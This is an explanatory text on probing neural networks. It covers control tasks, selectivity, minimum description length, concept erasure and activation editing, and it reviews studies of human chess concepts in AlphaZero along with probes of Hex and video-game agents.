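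A probe can be almost as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and then replaced all its weights above the word-embedding layer with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. A reader who saw only the 97.8% would credit almost all of it to what ELMo had learned.

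McGrath and colleagues' other control replaces the concept's value in each position with a random number drawn from a normal distribution. A linear probe with as many weights as positions can fit any labels, and this control checks that such fits don't get a high score. It is a weak test because the random numbers for the test positions are unrelated to those for the training positions, so even a very powerful probe should fail on them. A low score rules out errors such as duplicates shared between the two sets, but it doesn't show that the probe is too simple to learn the concept itself.

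### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can solve this task on new sentences only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

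| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it is also much better at learning arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe used, which is a weaker claim than saying that the network lacks the property.

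Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the real task and the control task. Similarly, if a probe's score rises from one AlphaZero layer to the next, the later layer may have computed the concept, or it may have made some other useful feature easier to read.

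Chess has no obvious equivalent of a word, because whole positions rarely repeat. A control task could instead give a random yes-or-no label to each square the player's king can stand on. A linear probe on the input would learn these labels perfectly, since one input plane marks the king's square and the probe needs only one weight per square. If the same probe scored 90% on a real concept, its selectivity would be −10 percentage points, even though it is as simple as a probe can be, because the input makes the control task so easy.

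*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with language models. Its new type of probe appeared to be the least selective of those compared, but tests on random networks suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the probe must learn random labels by itself, when the network may supply much of what the control task needs. Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity for a different reason. They argue that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation when some of language has to be memorised.

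In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used a control suited to board games. For an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, they rearranged the cells of every board by the same random permutation, kept the labels, and trained a second probe on the activations for the scrambled boards. A linear probe on the raw input would do equally well on both sets, because its weights can be rearranged to match the cells. Any advantage for the real boards must therefore come from the network. The control may still overstate how well the network represents the concepts, since scrambled boards are unlike any in the agent's training and could disrupt its activations in general.

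A control task can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a language model's activations from a given point in its written reasoning would let it answer correctly right away. Activations from earlier points succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting which point they came from. The control shuffled labels only among activations from the same point. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In chess, one could shuffle labels among positions with the same move number to check that a king-safety probe has not merely learned to recognise endgames.

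### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov proposed a measure that needs no separate control task to show how hard the probe had to work. Imagine that two people both have the activations for a set of positions, but only the sender knows the concept's values and has to transmit them. They proceed in blocks:

- The sender transmits the first block without any prediction, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible values.
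- Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
- The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
- They retrain the probe on the longer list and continue until the receiver has every label.

The total is the online description length:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(c_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid \mathbf{z}_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

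where $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. For one concept, the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after seeing the first block. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. For another concept, the probe reaches only 0.6 after the first block and 0.9 after the second, for a total of about 412 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the second concept took more data to learn. Sending either set of labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits.

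On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the control labels and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten versions of the probe. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Description length also separated the trained ELMo from the one with random weights much more clearly, at 192 kilobits against 294, while their accuracy differed by 2.1 points. A second version of the method, which directly counts the precision of the probe's weights in the description length, gave similar results.

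Researchers still use the method on language models, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). McGrath and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement on their sparse probes. But the method cannot distinguish a concept from a close correlate, because the correlate may be just as quick to learn.

### Correlated concepts

In the previous section's example, the player was ahead in material in 75% of positions with the bishop pair and 25% of positions without it. If a layer represented only material, a probe for the bishop pair could still be right 75% of the time on balanced data. Testing on new positions would not reveal this, because the same correlation holds there. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out test sets have this weakness.

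The simplest remedy is to choose test positions in which the correlation is absent. If half the positions in each class have a material lead, a probe that detects only material drops to 50%. A researcher can also ask how much the activations add to what the suspected correlate already gives. Pimentel and colleagues call this the gain:

$$G = I(c;\, \mathbf{z}) - I(c;\, k(\mathbf{z}))$$

where $k$ is a function that keeps only the baseline information. For a chess network, $k(\mathbf{z})$ could be the material balance. In their own study it was the identity of the word without its context, represented by an ordinary word vector. BERT improved on this baseline for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better at predicting grammatical relations between words, but even there it added at most 12%.

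Both remedies require the researcher to think of the correlate first, and the choice of data can introduce others. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that explanations of the same image classifier differed greatly depending on which data set supplied the concepts. A chess probe fitted to grandmaster games may likewise give a different answer from one fitted to an agent's own games, because grandmasters and the agent have different playing habits. An easy check is to fit the probe on one source and test it on the other. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the categories they were meant to explain, which makes it less plausible that the classifier relied on those concepts.

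An experiment could in principle show whether a network holds and uses a concept by changing that concept and nothing else, but in chess this is often impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in an absolute pin, where it shields its own king from an attacking piece. No edit to the board can make the queen safe from capture without changing something else. Suppose a white rook attacks a black queen with the black king directly behind it. Moving the queen out of the rook's line prevents its capture but puts the king in check. Removing the rook avoids the check but changes the material.

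### Editing the activations

The remaining possibility is that the network computes the concept but doesn't use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT by removing a property, such as part of speech, from the activations and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could detect a property was not correlated with how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions.

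Researchers can also set up positions that the agent wins only by using the concept, as Lovering and colleagues did in Hex. They did not check whether an error in the agent's representation of a particular board led to an error in its play on that board. To check this, a researcher has to edit the activations during the run and let the remaining layers compute a new policy and value.

**Adding a direction.** The edit is

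$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If $\mathbf{d}$ stands for "White can capture the queen", the policy should give more probability to moves that would capture it. That result would show that the later layers respond to the direction. A change of move alone shows very little, because a random vector of sufficient length will also change the move. The researcher should therefore predict the change in advance and compare it with the effect of random vectors of the same length.

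**Projecting a direction out.** To remove whatever the probe detects, subtract the part of $\mathbf{z}$ that lies along its weights:

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

One projection is often not enough to remove a concept. In the two-unit layer described earlier, the activations were $(c+n,\, n)$, where $c$ was the bishop pair and $n$ the material lead, and the probe's weights were (1, −1). The projection turns the activations into $(n + c/2,\; n + c/2)$. The old probe now always outputs zero, but both units still contain $c/2$. If $c$ and $n$ are independent coin flips, a new linear probe can still predict $c$ with an $r^2$ of 0.2.

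*Null It Out* (2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects out its weights as well, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. In the example, the second round removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves (0, 0), which erases the material as well as the bishop pair. Real layers have more dimensions, but *Shielded Representations* (2023) warns that every round shrinks the activations and that enough rounds reduce them to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from word vectors and compared 35 rounds with one projection derived from the class means. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and disturbed the relations between other words less.

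*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit after which no linear probe can beat a constant guess. For a yes-or-no concept it simplifies to

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{z}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}}\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights of an unpenalised least-squares probe, and $\mathbf{d}$ is the difference of class means. The formula measures the concept along the decoding direction and removes it along the encoding direction. In the example it gives $(n + \tfrac12,\; n)$, with no trace of the bishop pair and the material intact. Chess allows an even more precise version, because a program can compute the label of every position:

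$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - (c - \bar{c})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Both versions only prevent linear probes fitted to the whole data set from finding the concept. AlphaZero's next block is nonlinear, so it may still recover the concept. A linear probe can also detect the concept within middlegames or endgames but not across all positions, if the correlations in the two phases have opposite signs and cancel when pooled. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes removing a concept over the whole data set from removing it within each group.

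If removing a direction changes how the agent plays, the agent relied on something along that direction, which could be the concept or a correlate. If its play doesn't change, the network may not use the concept, may store a second copy of it, or may compute it again in later layers. For example, the activations at layer 5 probably still encode where the bishops are, so later layers can compute the bishop pair from that information.

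**Swapping activations between inputs.** The researcher runs the network on position A, which lacks the concept, and on position B, which has it, then copies activations from B into the run on A. In AlphaZero, copying the whole layer proves nothing. Everything after layer $l$ depends only on $\mathbf{z}^l$, so the network must output exactly what it would for B. The swap has to be partial, for example a few squares, a few channels, or one direction:

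$$\mathbf{z}_A' = \mathbf{z}_A + \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{z}_B - \mathbf{z}_A)}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}}\,\mathbf{d}$$

If the output for A moves towards the output for B, the swapped part carries some of the difference between the two positions that affects the network's output. Whether that difference is the concept depends on how well the researcher matched the positions in other respects.

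### Edits outside the normal range

Training adjusts the later layers only for activations that real positions produce, so their response to an extreme edit is largely arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues give this as their main worry about editing activations. Such edits are easy to make by accident. For example, adding (1, −1) to the activations (0, 0) produces a negative number, which AlphaZero's layers never output. If the agent then blunders, the cause may be general disruption, and if its play stays the same, the later layers may have failed to respond to an input unlike any they were trained on.

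A researcher can choose $\alpha$ so that the probe's output stays within the range it has on real positions, and check that probes for unrelated concepts give the same readings as before. Even if every unit also stays within its usual range, the edited activations may not correspond to any real position. Suppose a layer has separate directions for "rook on a1", "queen on a8" and "White can capture the queen". Switching on only the third, on a board where no white piece attacks the queen, creates a combination that no real position has. An edit that isolates one concept more cleanly may therefore produce activations less like those of a real position. Swapping activations between two similar positions gives more realistic values but usually changes several concepts at once.

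A good benchmark for an edit is how the agent behaves when the concept really is present. To test their language models this way, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations to suggest, for example, that the opponent held a stronger card. They then compared the model's choices with those it made when the opponent really held one. They tried step sizes from 1 to 20 and chose the best using separate trials. In repeated two-choice games, the edit moved play towards the benchmark in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The results stayed near 50% for one model in a poker game, and also in a word game, where the direction came from the model's word vectors instead of a trained probe.

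These models used some of the information they contained badly. In the two-choice games, a player who chose the best reply to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. That comparison involves no editing, so it avoids the problem of abnormal activations. The weak effect of the edits is harder to interpret. The models may have made little use of the estimate, or the edits may have failed to change it properly, because probe weights are often a poor direction for changing a concept.

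## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

In November 2021, McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain posted the first large study to apply linear probes to AlphaZero's chess network. They wanted to know which human concepts the network comes to encode, when in training, and in which layers. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author. *PNAS* published a revised version a year later, and other researchers have since used the study's method on other chess networks.

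### The concepts and the training run

The list has 209 concepts, 93 of which come from Stockfish 8. These are its total score and the components of that score, such as material, king safety, mobility, space and threats. Most come in several versions, for the middlegame, the endgame, or a blend of the two that depends on how far the game has progressed. McGrath and colleagues chose this old version of Stockfish because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail.

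The researchers wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. In one small group, a concept is true if the human player went on to capture a piece on a certain square. No probe could predict these labels perfectly, because two players may choose different moves in the same position.

The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps, slightly longer than the original training run. Each step adjusted the parameters on 4,096 positions from recent self-play, and every 1,000 steps the updated network replaced the one used to generate games. They used a separate probe for each of 209 concepts at each of 20 layers, or 4,180 probes per checkpoint (a saved version of the network). They probed the network without the tree search.

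Early in training, the network has learned only from nearly random play, so the test positions, which all came from human games, are unlike those it has trained on. This may lower some of the early scores.

### Reading a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues show all of a concept's scores in a single what-when-where plot. One axis is the layer, the other is the training step, and the height at each point is the probe's score on test positions. Two of the controls described earlier lie along the plot's edges, with the raw input at layer 0 and the untrained network at step 0.

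| Shape of the plot | Example | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High everywhere, including both edges | The number of pieces one side has | The probe can read the concept from the input |
| Low at both edges, higher in later layers after training | Whether the player can capture the opposing queen | Training led the network to compute something that makes the concept easy to read |
| High in early layers, then lower | Stockfish's threats score | Later layers discard the information or store it differently |
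| Low everywhere | The number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | The network lacks the concept, or a sparse linear probe cannot read it |

McGrath and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes predicted Stockfish's total score, because it combines all of Stockfish's other terms. The probes' $r^2$ is very low early in training, starts to climb after 16,000 steps and levels off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it is above 0.75 after ten layers.

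Some of that rise may come from material alone. The sparse probes could predict the difference in material from the trained network's activations but not from the raw input, so they would predict the total score better even if the network had learned nothing else about evaluation. A researcher could estimate this effect by predicting the total score from only the piece counts and measuring how much more accurate the activation probes are.

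Probe scores for checks and queen captures rise steadily over the first layers of the trained network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network computes the possible moves over several layers.

A position contains a mate threat when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Unlike most of the other concepts, this one keeps getting easier to predict through to the end of the network. The 2021 preprint concludes that training has produced "at least a single-move lookahead" in the network itself. The journal version says only that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded".

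The caution is justified because a network can recognise a mating pattern without working through any moves. The probe may also respond to something simpler, such as enemy pieces close to an exposed king. A harder test would use negative examples with the same attackers around the king but one escape square.

### The change around 32,000 steps

For many concepts, the probe scores stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly with depth and usually level off past layer 10.

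The network's choice of moves changes at about the same time. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy gives roughly equal probability to every opening move. Over the next 30,000 or so, the probability shifts towards 1. e4 and 1. d4, the two most popular first moves among human players. The four most conventional replies to 1. e4 together start with 20% of the probability, as expected if all twenty legal replies are equally likely, and rise to 80% by 60,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise good openings once it has the right concepts. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but much else in the network improves during the same period, so the timing alone cannot show that the concepts caused the better openings.

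Kramnik's analysis gives some independent support. Before he had seen the other results, he studied games between checkpoints from a single training run:

- 16,000 against 32,000 steps. The later version won all 100 games. Kramnik thought the earlier one had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth and lost material in exchanges.
- 32,000 against 64,000 steps. The later version won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. He saw the main difference in king safety, as the earlier version underestimated attacks against its king and overestimated its own.
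- 64,000 against 128,000 steps. The later version won 52 games and lost 8. It was better at judging which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material.

So Kramnik saw material first and king safety later, which is also the order that the researchers found in the value output.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" repeats the probing on a second training run with a different random seed and reports very similar plots. The concepts seem to develop more consistently across runs than opening preferences do. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply 3...Nf6 or 3...a6. Two of four runs gave 3...Nf6 about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave it less than 8%. The probing used the same labels and the same kind of probe for both seeds, so the similar plots do not rule out flaws in the method.

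DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so nobody outside the company can rerun the study. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, produced similar plots for nine concepts in open-source networks with nearly the same architecture.

### Pawn concepts that the probes could not find

Some concepts score low even at their best layer and checkpoint, and a few stay close to zero everywhere. A disproportionate number of them are about pawns. One example is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop, which matters to chess players because those pawns block the bishop.

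This concept is harder to compute than it looks. Let $L$ and $D$ be the numbers of pawns on light and dark squares, and let $b$ be 1 if the bishop moves on light squares and 0 if it moves on dark ones. The count is then

$$bL + (1-b)D$$

If five pawns are on light squares and two are on dark squares, the number of pawns on the bishop's colour is 5 for a light-squared bishop and 2 for a dark-squared one. If the pawns are the other way round, the numbers are 2 and 5. Because the effect of the bishop's colour depends on the pawns, no weighted sum of the input planes can give the right number in every case. The network would have to compute it, and doing so may not help it play.

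But the method could also miss a pawn concept that the network does compute. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the L1 penalty causes this, because it penalizes concepts more heavily when they involve many pieces.

The penalty's effect also depends on a concept's numerical range. If a concept's values are divided by 10, the weights needed to predict it and the penalty both become ten times smaller, but the squared error becomes a hundred times smaller, so the penalty counts ten times as much relative to the error. Differences in pawn counts are usually small numbers, so the same $\lambda$ can shrink the weights for them proportionally more than the weights for a concept with a wide range, unless the researcher first puts all concepts on the same scale.

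A simple check would be to rescale the labels, weaken the penalty and refit the probes. If a pawn concept then scored well in the trained network but not in the untrained one or the raw input, the probe would have caused the original failure.

### Scores that peak early and then fall

In well-trained networks, the linear probe scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms peak in an early layer and then drop sharply. Imbalance compares the types of piece each side has, and gives a bonus, for example, to a bishop pair against a bishop and a knight. A linear probe can no longer recover imbalance by the last layer before the policy and value heads.

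A simple count of material, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, becomes easier to predict in deeper layers, while Stockfish's own material score, which also includes terms that depend on the position, becomes harder to predict. The later layers therefore seem to keep a compact measure of who has more material.

To explain the drop, McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or may encode it in a nonlinear way that their probes cannot detect. They think these concepts probably help later layers without feeding directly into the policy or value. The plots alone cannot establish that, because an early layer could contain information that no later layer uses.

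Because residual blocks add to their input, information from early layers remains unless a later block cancels it or adds other signals to the same units. The information may therefore still be linearly encoded in later layers, but spread over more units, or over units with smaller activations, so that the L1 penalty keeps a probe from recovering it.

Two more probes at the last layer could separate these explanations:

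| What happened to the information | Linear probe without a penalty | Small nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| It spread over more units | Finds it | Finds it |
| The network re-encoded it nonlinearly | Fails | Finds it |
| The network discarded it | Fails | Fails |

The last entry in the table needs a control in which the same probe is trained on the raw input. The last layer probably still contains most of the piece positions, and a nonlinear probe could compute the threats from them. If the probe needs far fewer examples to learn threats from the last layer than from the raw input, that layer has kept a processed version of the threats.

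AlphaZero's design also suggests how to build the nonlinear probe. The value head combines the 256 numbers at each square separately, applies a ReLU, and then takes a weighted sum over the board. A probe with the same structure and size can find only what the value head could also extract. If this probe can't find a concept, the value output almost certainly doesn't depend on that concept directly.

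Neither probe would show whether the network used threats to compute its output. To test that, the researcher would have to remove the threats direction at the layer where the score peaks and see whether the moves or the value change.

The fall may also reflect a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. In the later layers, imbalance becomes less predictable after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also report that as AlphaZero gets stronger, its activations become more correlated with Stockfish's threats score and then less. A player that improves on Stockfish's judgement of threats might still detect every threat but weigh them differently. The high scores for queen captures and mate threats fit this explanation, since those concepts involve no judgement about how much a threat matters.

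A more recent network shows the same pattern. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), logistic probes for six human concepts were 70–85% accurate in layers 2 to 5, but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. The later layers may still encode the same concepts nonlinearly, so the probe results don't establish the shift from human-like to "alien" thinking that the paper describes.

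### Where the probe disagreed with Stockfish

A probe's errors can be informative if they have something in common. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. About 15 of the 30,000 test positions had errors above the 99.95th percentile. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

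Many of these positions are halfway through an exchange of queens. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White can take back. White is 9 points behind on the usual scale, but will be level after the recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the position before the recapture, so it puts White far behind. This does little harm to Stockfish's play, because its search continues to the end of an exchange before relying on the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the recapture into account. If so, the probe's prediction, which is based on the network's activations, would be closer to the true state of the game than the label it was trained to match.

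A less interesting explanation is that a penalised regression tends to predict values too close to the average, so its largest errors often fall on the most extreme scores. In human games, players who are a queen down usually resign unless they can win it back. Positions with very low Stockfish scores may therefore often come from the middle of a queen exchange, and even a probe with no information about captures would make large errors there.

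However, an extreme Stockfish score alone does not seem to be enough to produce a large error. In a two-dimensional plot that placed positions with similar activations close together, the outliers formed clusters. Other positions with extreme scores formed separate clusters, many of which contained no outliers. A direct test would compare the 12 positions with others that have equally low scores but no capturable queen.

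McGrath and colleagues say they did not choose this example for its result. It was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and they did not tune the cut-off. They think it is probably exceptional and that most probe errors are failures of the regression.

### Predicting the value output from human concepts

The probes show which concepts a researcher can recover from the activations, but not how those concepts relate to the network's outputs. To study that, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second kind of model, which predicts the value output $v$ directly from the concepts:

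$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is a list of concept values for the position, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of the network's value output. The weights were fitted to 100,000 positions at each checkpoint by minimising the absolute error.

In the first version, $\mathbf{c}$ contains only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of each piece in pawns. For example, weights of 0.15 for a pawn and 0.75 for a rook would make a rook worth five pawns. After 128,000 steps, the fitted values were close to those chess players normally use, although no one had given them to AlphaZero.

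The second version uses six of Stockfish's terms, each divided by its standard deviation so that the weights are comparable. At the start of training, none of the weights differs significantly from zero. The weights for material and space become significant by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility become significant only after 8,000 steps and do not grow much until 32,000. Imbalance gets a very small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon returns to about zero. This is consistent with the probes not detecting imbalance in the last layer.

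The weights do not directly measure how much the network relies on each concept, because Stockfish's terms are correlated and a regression can give nearly all the weight to one of two correlated terms. Imbalance and material both depend on which pieces are on the board, so material may account for some of the effect of imbalance. The same problem affects the order in which the concepts appear, although Kramnik's observations make that order more credible.

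### How far the correlations reach

The probes provide good evidence that many human concepts are easy to read from AlphaZero's middle layers, and that training makes them so. Probes on the raw input or the untrained network do not score as well for those concepts. The second training run gave similar results, so the finding is not an accident of one random seed.

The value regression relates the concepts to the network's output without using the activations, so it does not show that the network uses the directions the probes find. A probe might recover king safety at layer 10, and the value output might fall when Stockfish scores the king as unsafe, while the network computed its value from something else, such as the number of enemy pieces near the king. That number would be correlated with both the activations and the value, so the probe and the regression could both detect king safety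 even if no later layer used the king-safety direction.

McGrath and colleagues did not change activations or positions to test a concept's effect. Lovering and colleagues found similar probing results in Hex, and they also tested the agent's play.

The study can also find only the concepts its researchers listed. If AlphaZero has a useful concept that no human player has thought of, none of the 209 probes is designed to find it. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, calls the work a significant improvement but raises the concern that it will be hard to extend to fields where nobody can write reliable code for the concepts.

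### Looking for structure without labels

To look beyond their list, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which breaks a large table of non-negative numbers into a small set of recurring patterns. It suits AlphaZero because ReLU leaves no negative activations. The table for one layer has a row for each square of each position and a column for each of the layer's 256 channels. NMF approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

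$$\mathbf{Z} \approx \boldsymbol{\Omega}\,\mathbf{F}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Omega} \ge 0,\; \mathbf{F} \ge 0$$

Each row of $\mathbf{F}$ is a factor, a pattern of activity across the 256 channels. Each row of $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$ gives the amount of each factor at one square. In a toy layer with three channels, the factors might be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A square with activations (2, 2, 5) has 2 units of the first factor and 5 of the second.

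A factor is a direction, like a concept vector, but it covers the channels at a single square instead of the whole layer. Researchers can map the amount of a factor on each square of the board and look for a pattern. The fit uses no concept labels, and researchers interpret the factors only afterwards.

McGrath and colleagues computed 36 factors for each of the 20 layers and published maps of them online. Some factors relate to the moves available to a player, and their maps fill in over several layers. This supports the conclusion from the probes that the network computes possible moves gradually, and the evidence does not depend on the probes' labels or L1 penalty.

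NMF chooses the factors that best reconstruct the activations, so it can miss a concept that produces only small activations, even if that concept strongly affects the chosen move. A person who looks at hundreds of maps may also find a few that resemble a familiar idea by chance. A researcher can test an interpretation by writing a function for the suspected concept and comparing its output with the factor on new positions.

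Most of the factors in the later layers are still unexplained, and probe scores for most human concepts level off or fall after about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues interpret these scores to mean that the human concepts they tested mainly describe the earlier layers, and that the later layers either select moves or compute features they did not test for. They conclude that understanding the later layers will require new ways of discovering concepts.

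## Probes in other games and other chess engines

McGrath and colleagues studied one kind of network in one game, using concepts that a program could label. Other researchers have looked for concepts in agents that play video games, Hex and small versions of chess, and in chess networks that learned from engines or human games. They also found human concepts in the activations, but many left out the controls that would show how much of a probe's score is due to the network, and only a few tested whether the network uses the concepts.

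### Video-game agents, 2018 and 2019

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), by Jaderberg and colleagues, describes agents that learned to play Capture the Flag in the shooter Quake III Arena. The agents received only the screen's pixels and the game points, and learned by playing thousands of matches in parallel, with and against each other. The paper reports that their internal representation encodes high-level knowledge of the game. This is a stronger result than it would be for AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's input already lists every piece by type and square, while a linear probe on raw pixels would do poorly at identifying even the player who carries the flag.

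OpenAI Five was a team of agents that played Dota 2, a game that takes thousands of actions to win. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained a model on the agents' hidden states to identify their plans and subgoals. They found evidence that the agents planned towards subgoals minutes before carrying them out, and examined the model's predictions during the April 2019 games against the world champions, OG.

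A correct prediction does not by itself show that the agent has a plan. If a building is badly defended, a model could predict an attack on it from hidden states that record only the defence. The result therefore needs a control in which a model makes the same prediction from the raw input.

Linear probes can also be used to benchmark methods of training networks. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand et al., 2019) compares ways to train an encoder, a network that turns the screen into a vector, without labels or rewards. The paper froze each encoder and fitted a linear probe for every factor identified in a game, such as an object's position. The screens came from an agent that moved at random or from one trained by reinforcement learning for 50 million steps, with a fifth of its actions replaced by random ones to add variety. These agents only supplied the screens,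 so the probe scores measure the encoders, not what a game-playing agent has learned.

### Hex: probes and play side by side

Lovering and colleagues tested both what an AlphaZero agent's network encodes and what the agent can do. In Hex, two players take turns to fill cells, and the winner is the first to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. The agent, which Andy Jones had trained on a 9×9 board, has eight layers of 512 units. As Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional program. (Black moves first and can always win with perfect play.)

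The nine concepts are patterns that players learn from strategy guides. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces that do not touch share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player connects the pieces by filling the other. Others are larger connections, connections to an edge, and two patterns related to ladders, which are forced sequences of moves along an edge. The last two are dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which one player effectively already owns.

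For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards and reserved about 500 for testing. Positive examples contain the pattern plus random enemy pieces. Negative examples have the same numbers of pieces, but the pattern's pieces are scattered, so a probe cannot tell the two kinds apart by counting pieces. The researchers also made a second version of each set, in which extra pieces connect the pattern to the edges so that using it wins the game. They call the concept short-term on these boards and long-term on the original ones.

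The researchers then built 100 boards per concept to test the agent's play. If the opponent plays into a bridge, for example, the agent must answer in the other cell or lose. They used forced positions because AlphaZero gets the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. In one nearly won position, almost every move had a value above 0.98, and the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. For dead and captured cells, the agent passed the test if it left them empty for the rest of the game.

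| Concepts | Linear probes | Play at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges and other connections | High selectivity, slightly lower on long-term boards | The agent can use them to win |
| Ladder patterns | Easy to detect, but low selectivity | The agent can use them to win |
| Dead and captured cells | Lower selectivity | The agent fills such cells in about 25% of tests |

The probes and the tests of play give conflicting results for ladders. Ladder patterns lie along the edges and can appear in only a few places, which probably explains why a probe could also learn them from the scrambled boards used as a control. The probes' low selectivity for ladders therefore does not mean that the network lacks the concept.

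The two methods agree on dead and captured cells, but the agent may fail either because it doesn't recognise a dead cell or because it recognises one and still fills it, since the wasted move carries no penalty. The lower probe scores support the first explanation, although training is unlikely to teach a network a distinction that never affects its reward.

The agent also started to pass the tests about halfway through training, before probe accuracy rose. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the tree search finds a concept first and the network then learns it, because training moves the policy towards the search's choices. However, a search can pass a forced test without any concept, by trying each reply and seeing which ones lose. The policy without search is a better measure of what the network has learned, and it began to pass later than the search did.

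In every forced position, the opponent is also about to complete a chain. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could therefore pass the tests by following the rule "block the chain", although pass rates differed somewhat between concepts.

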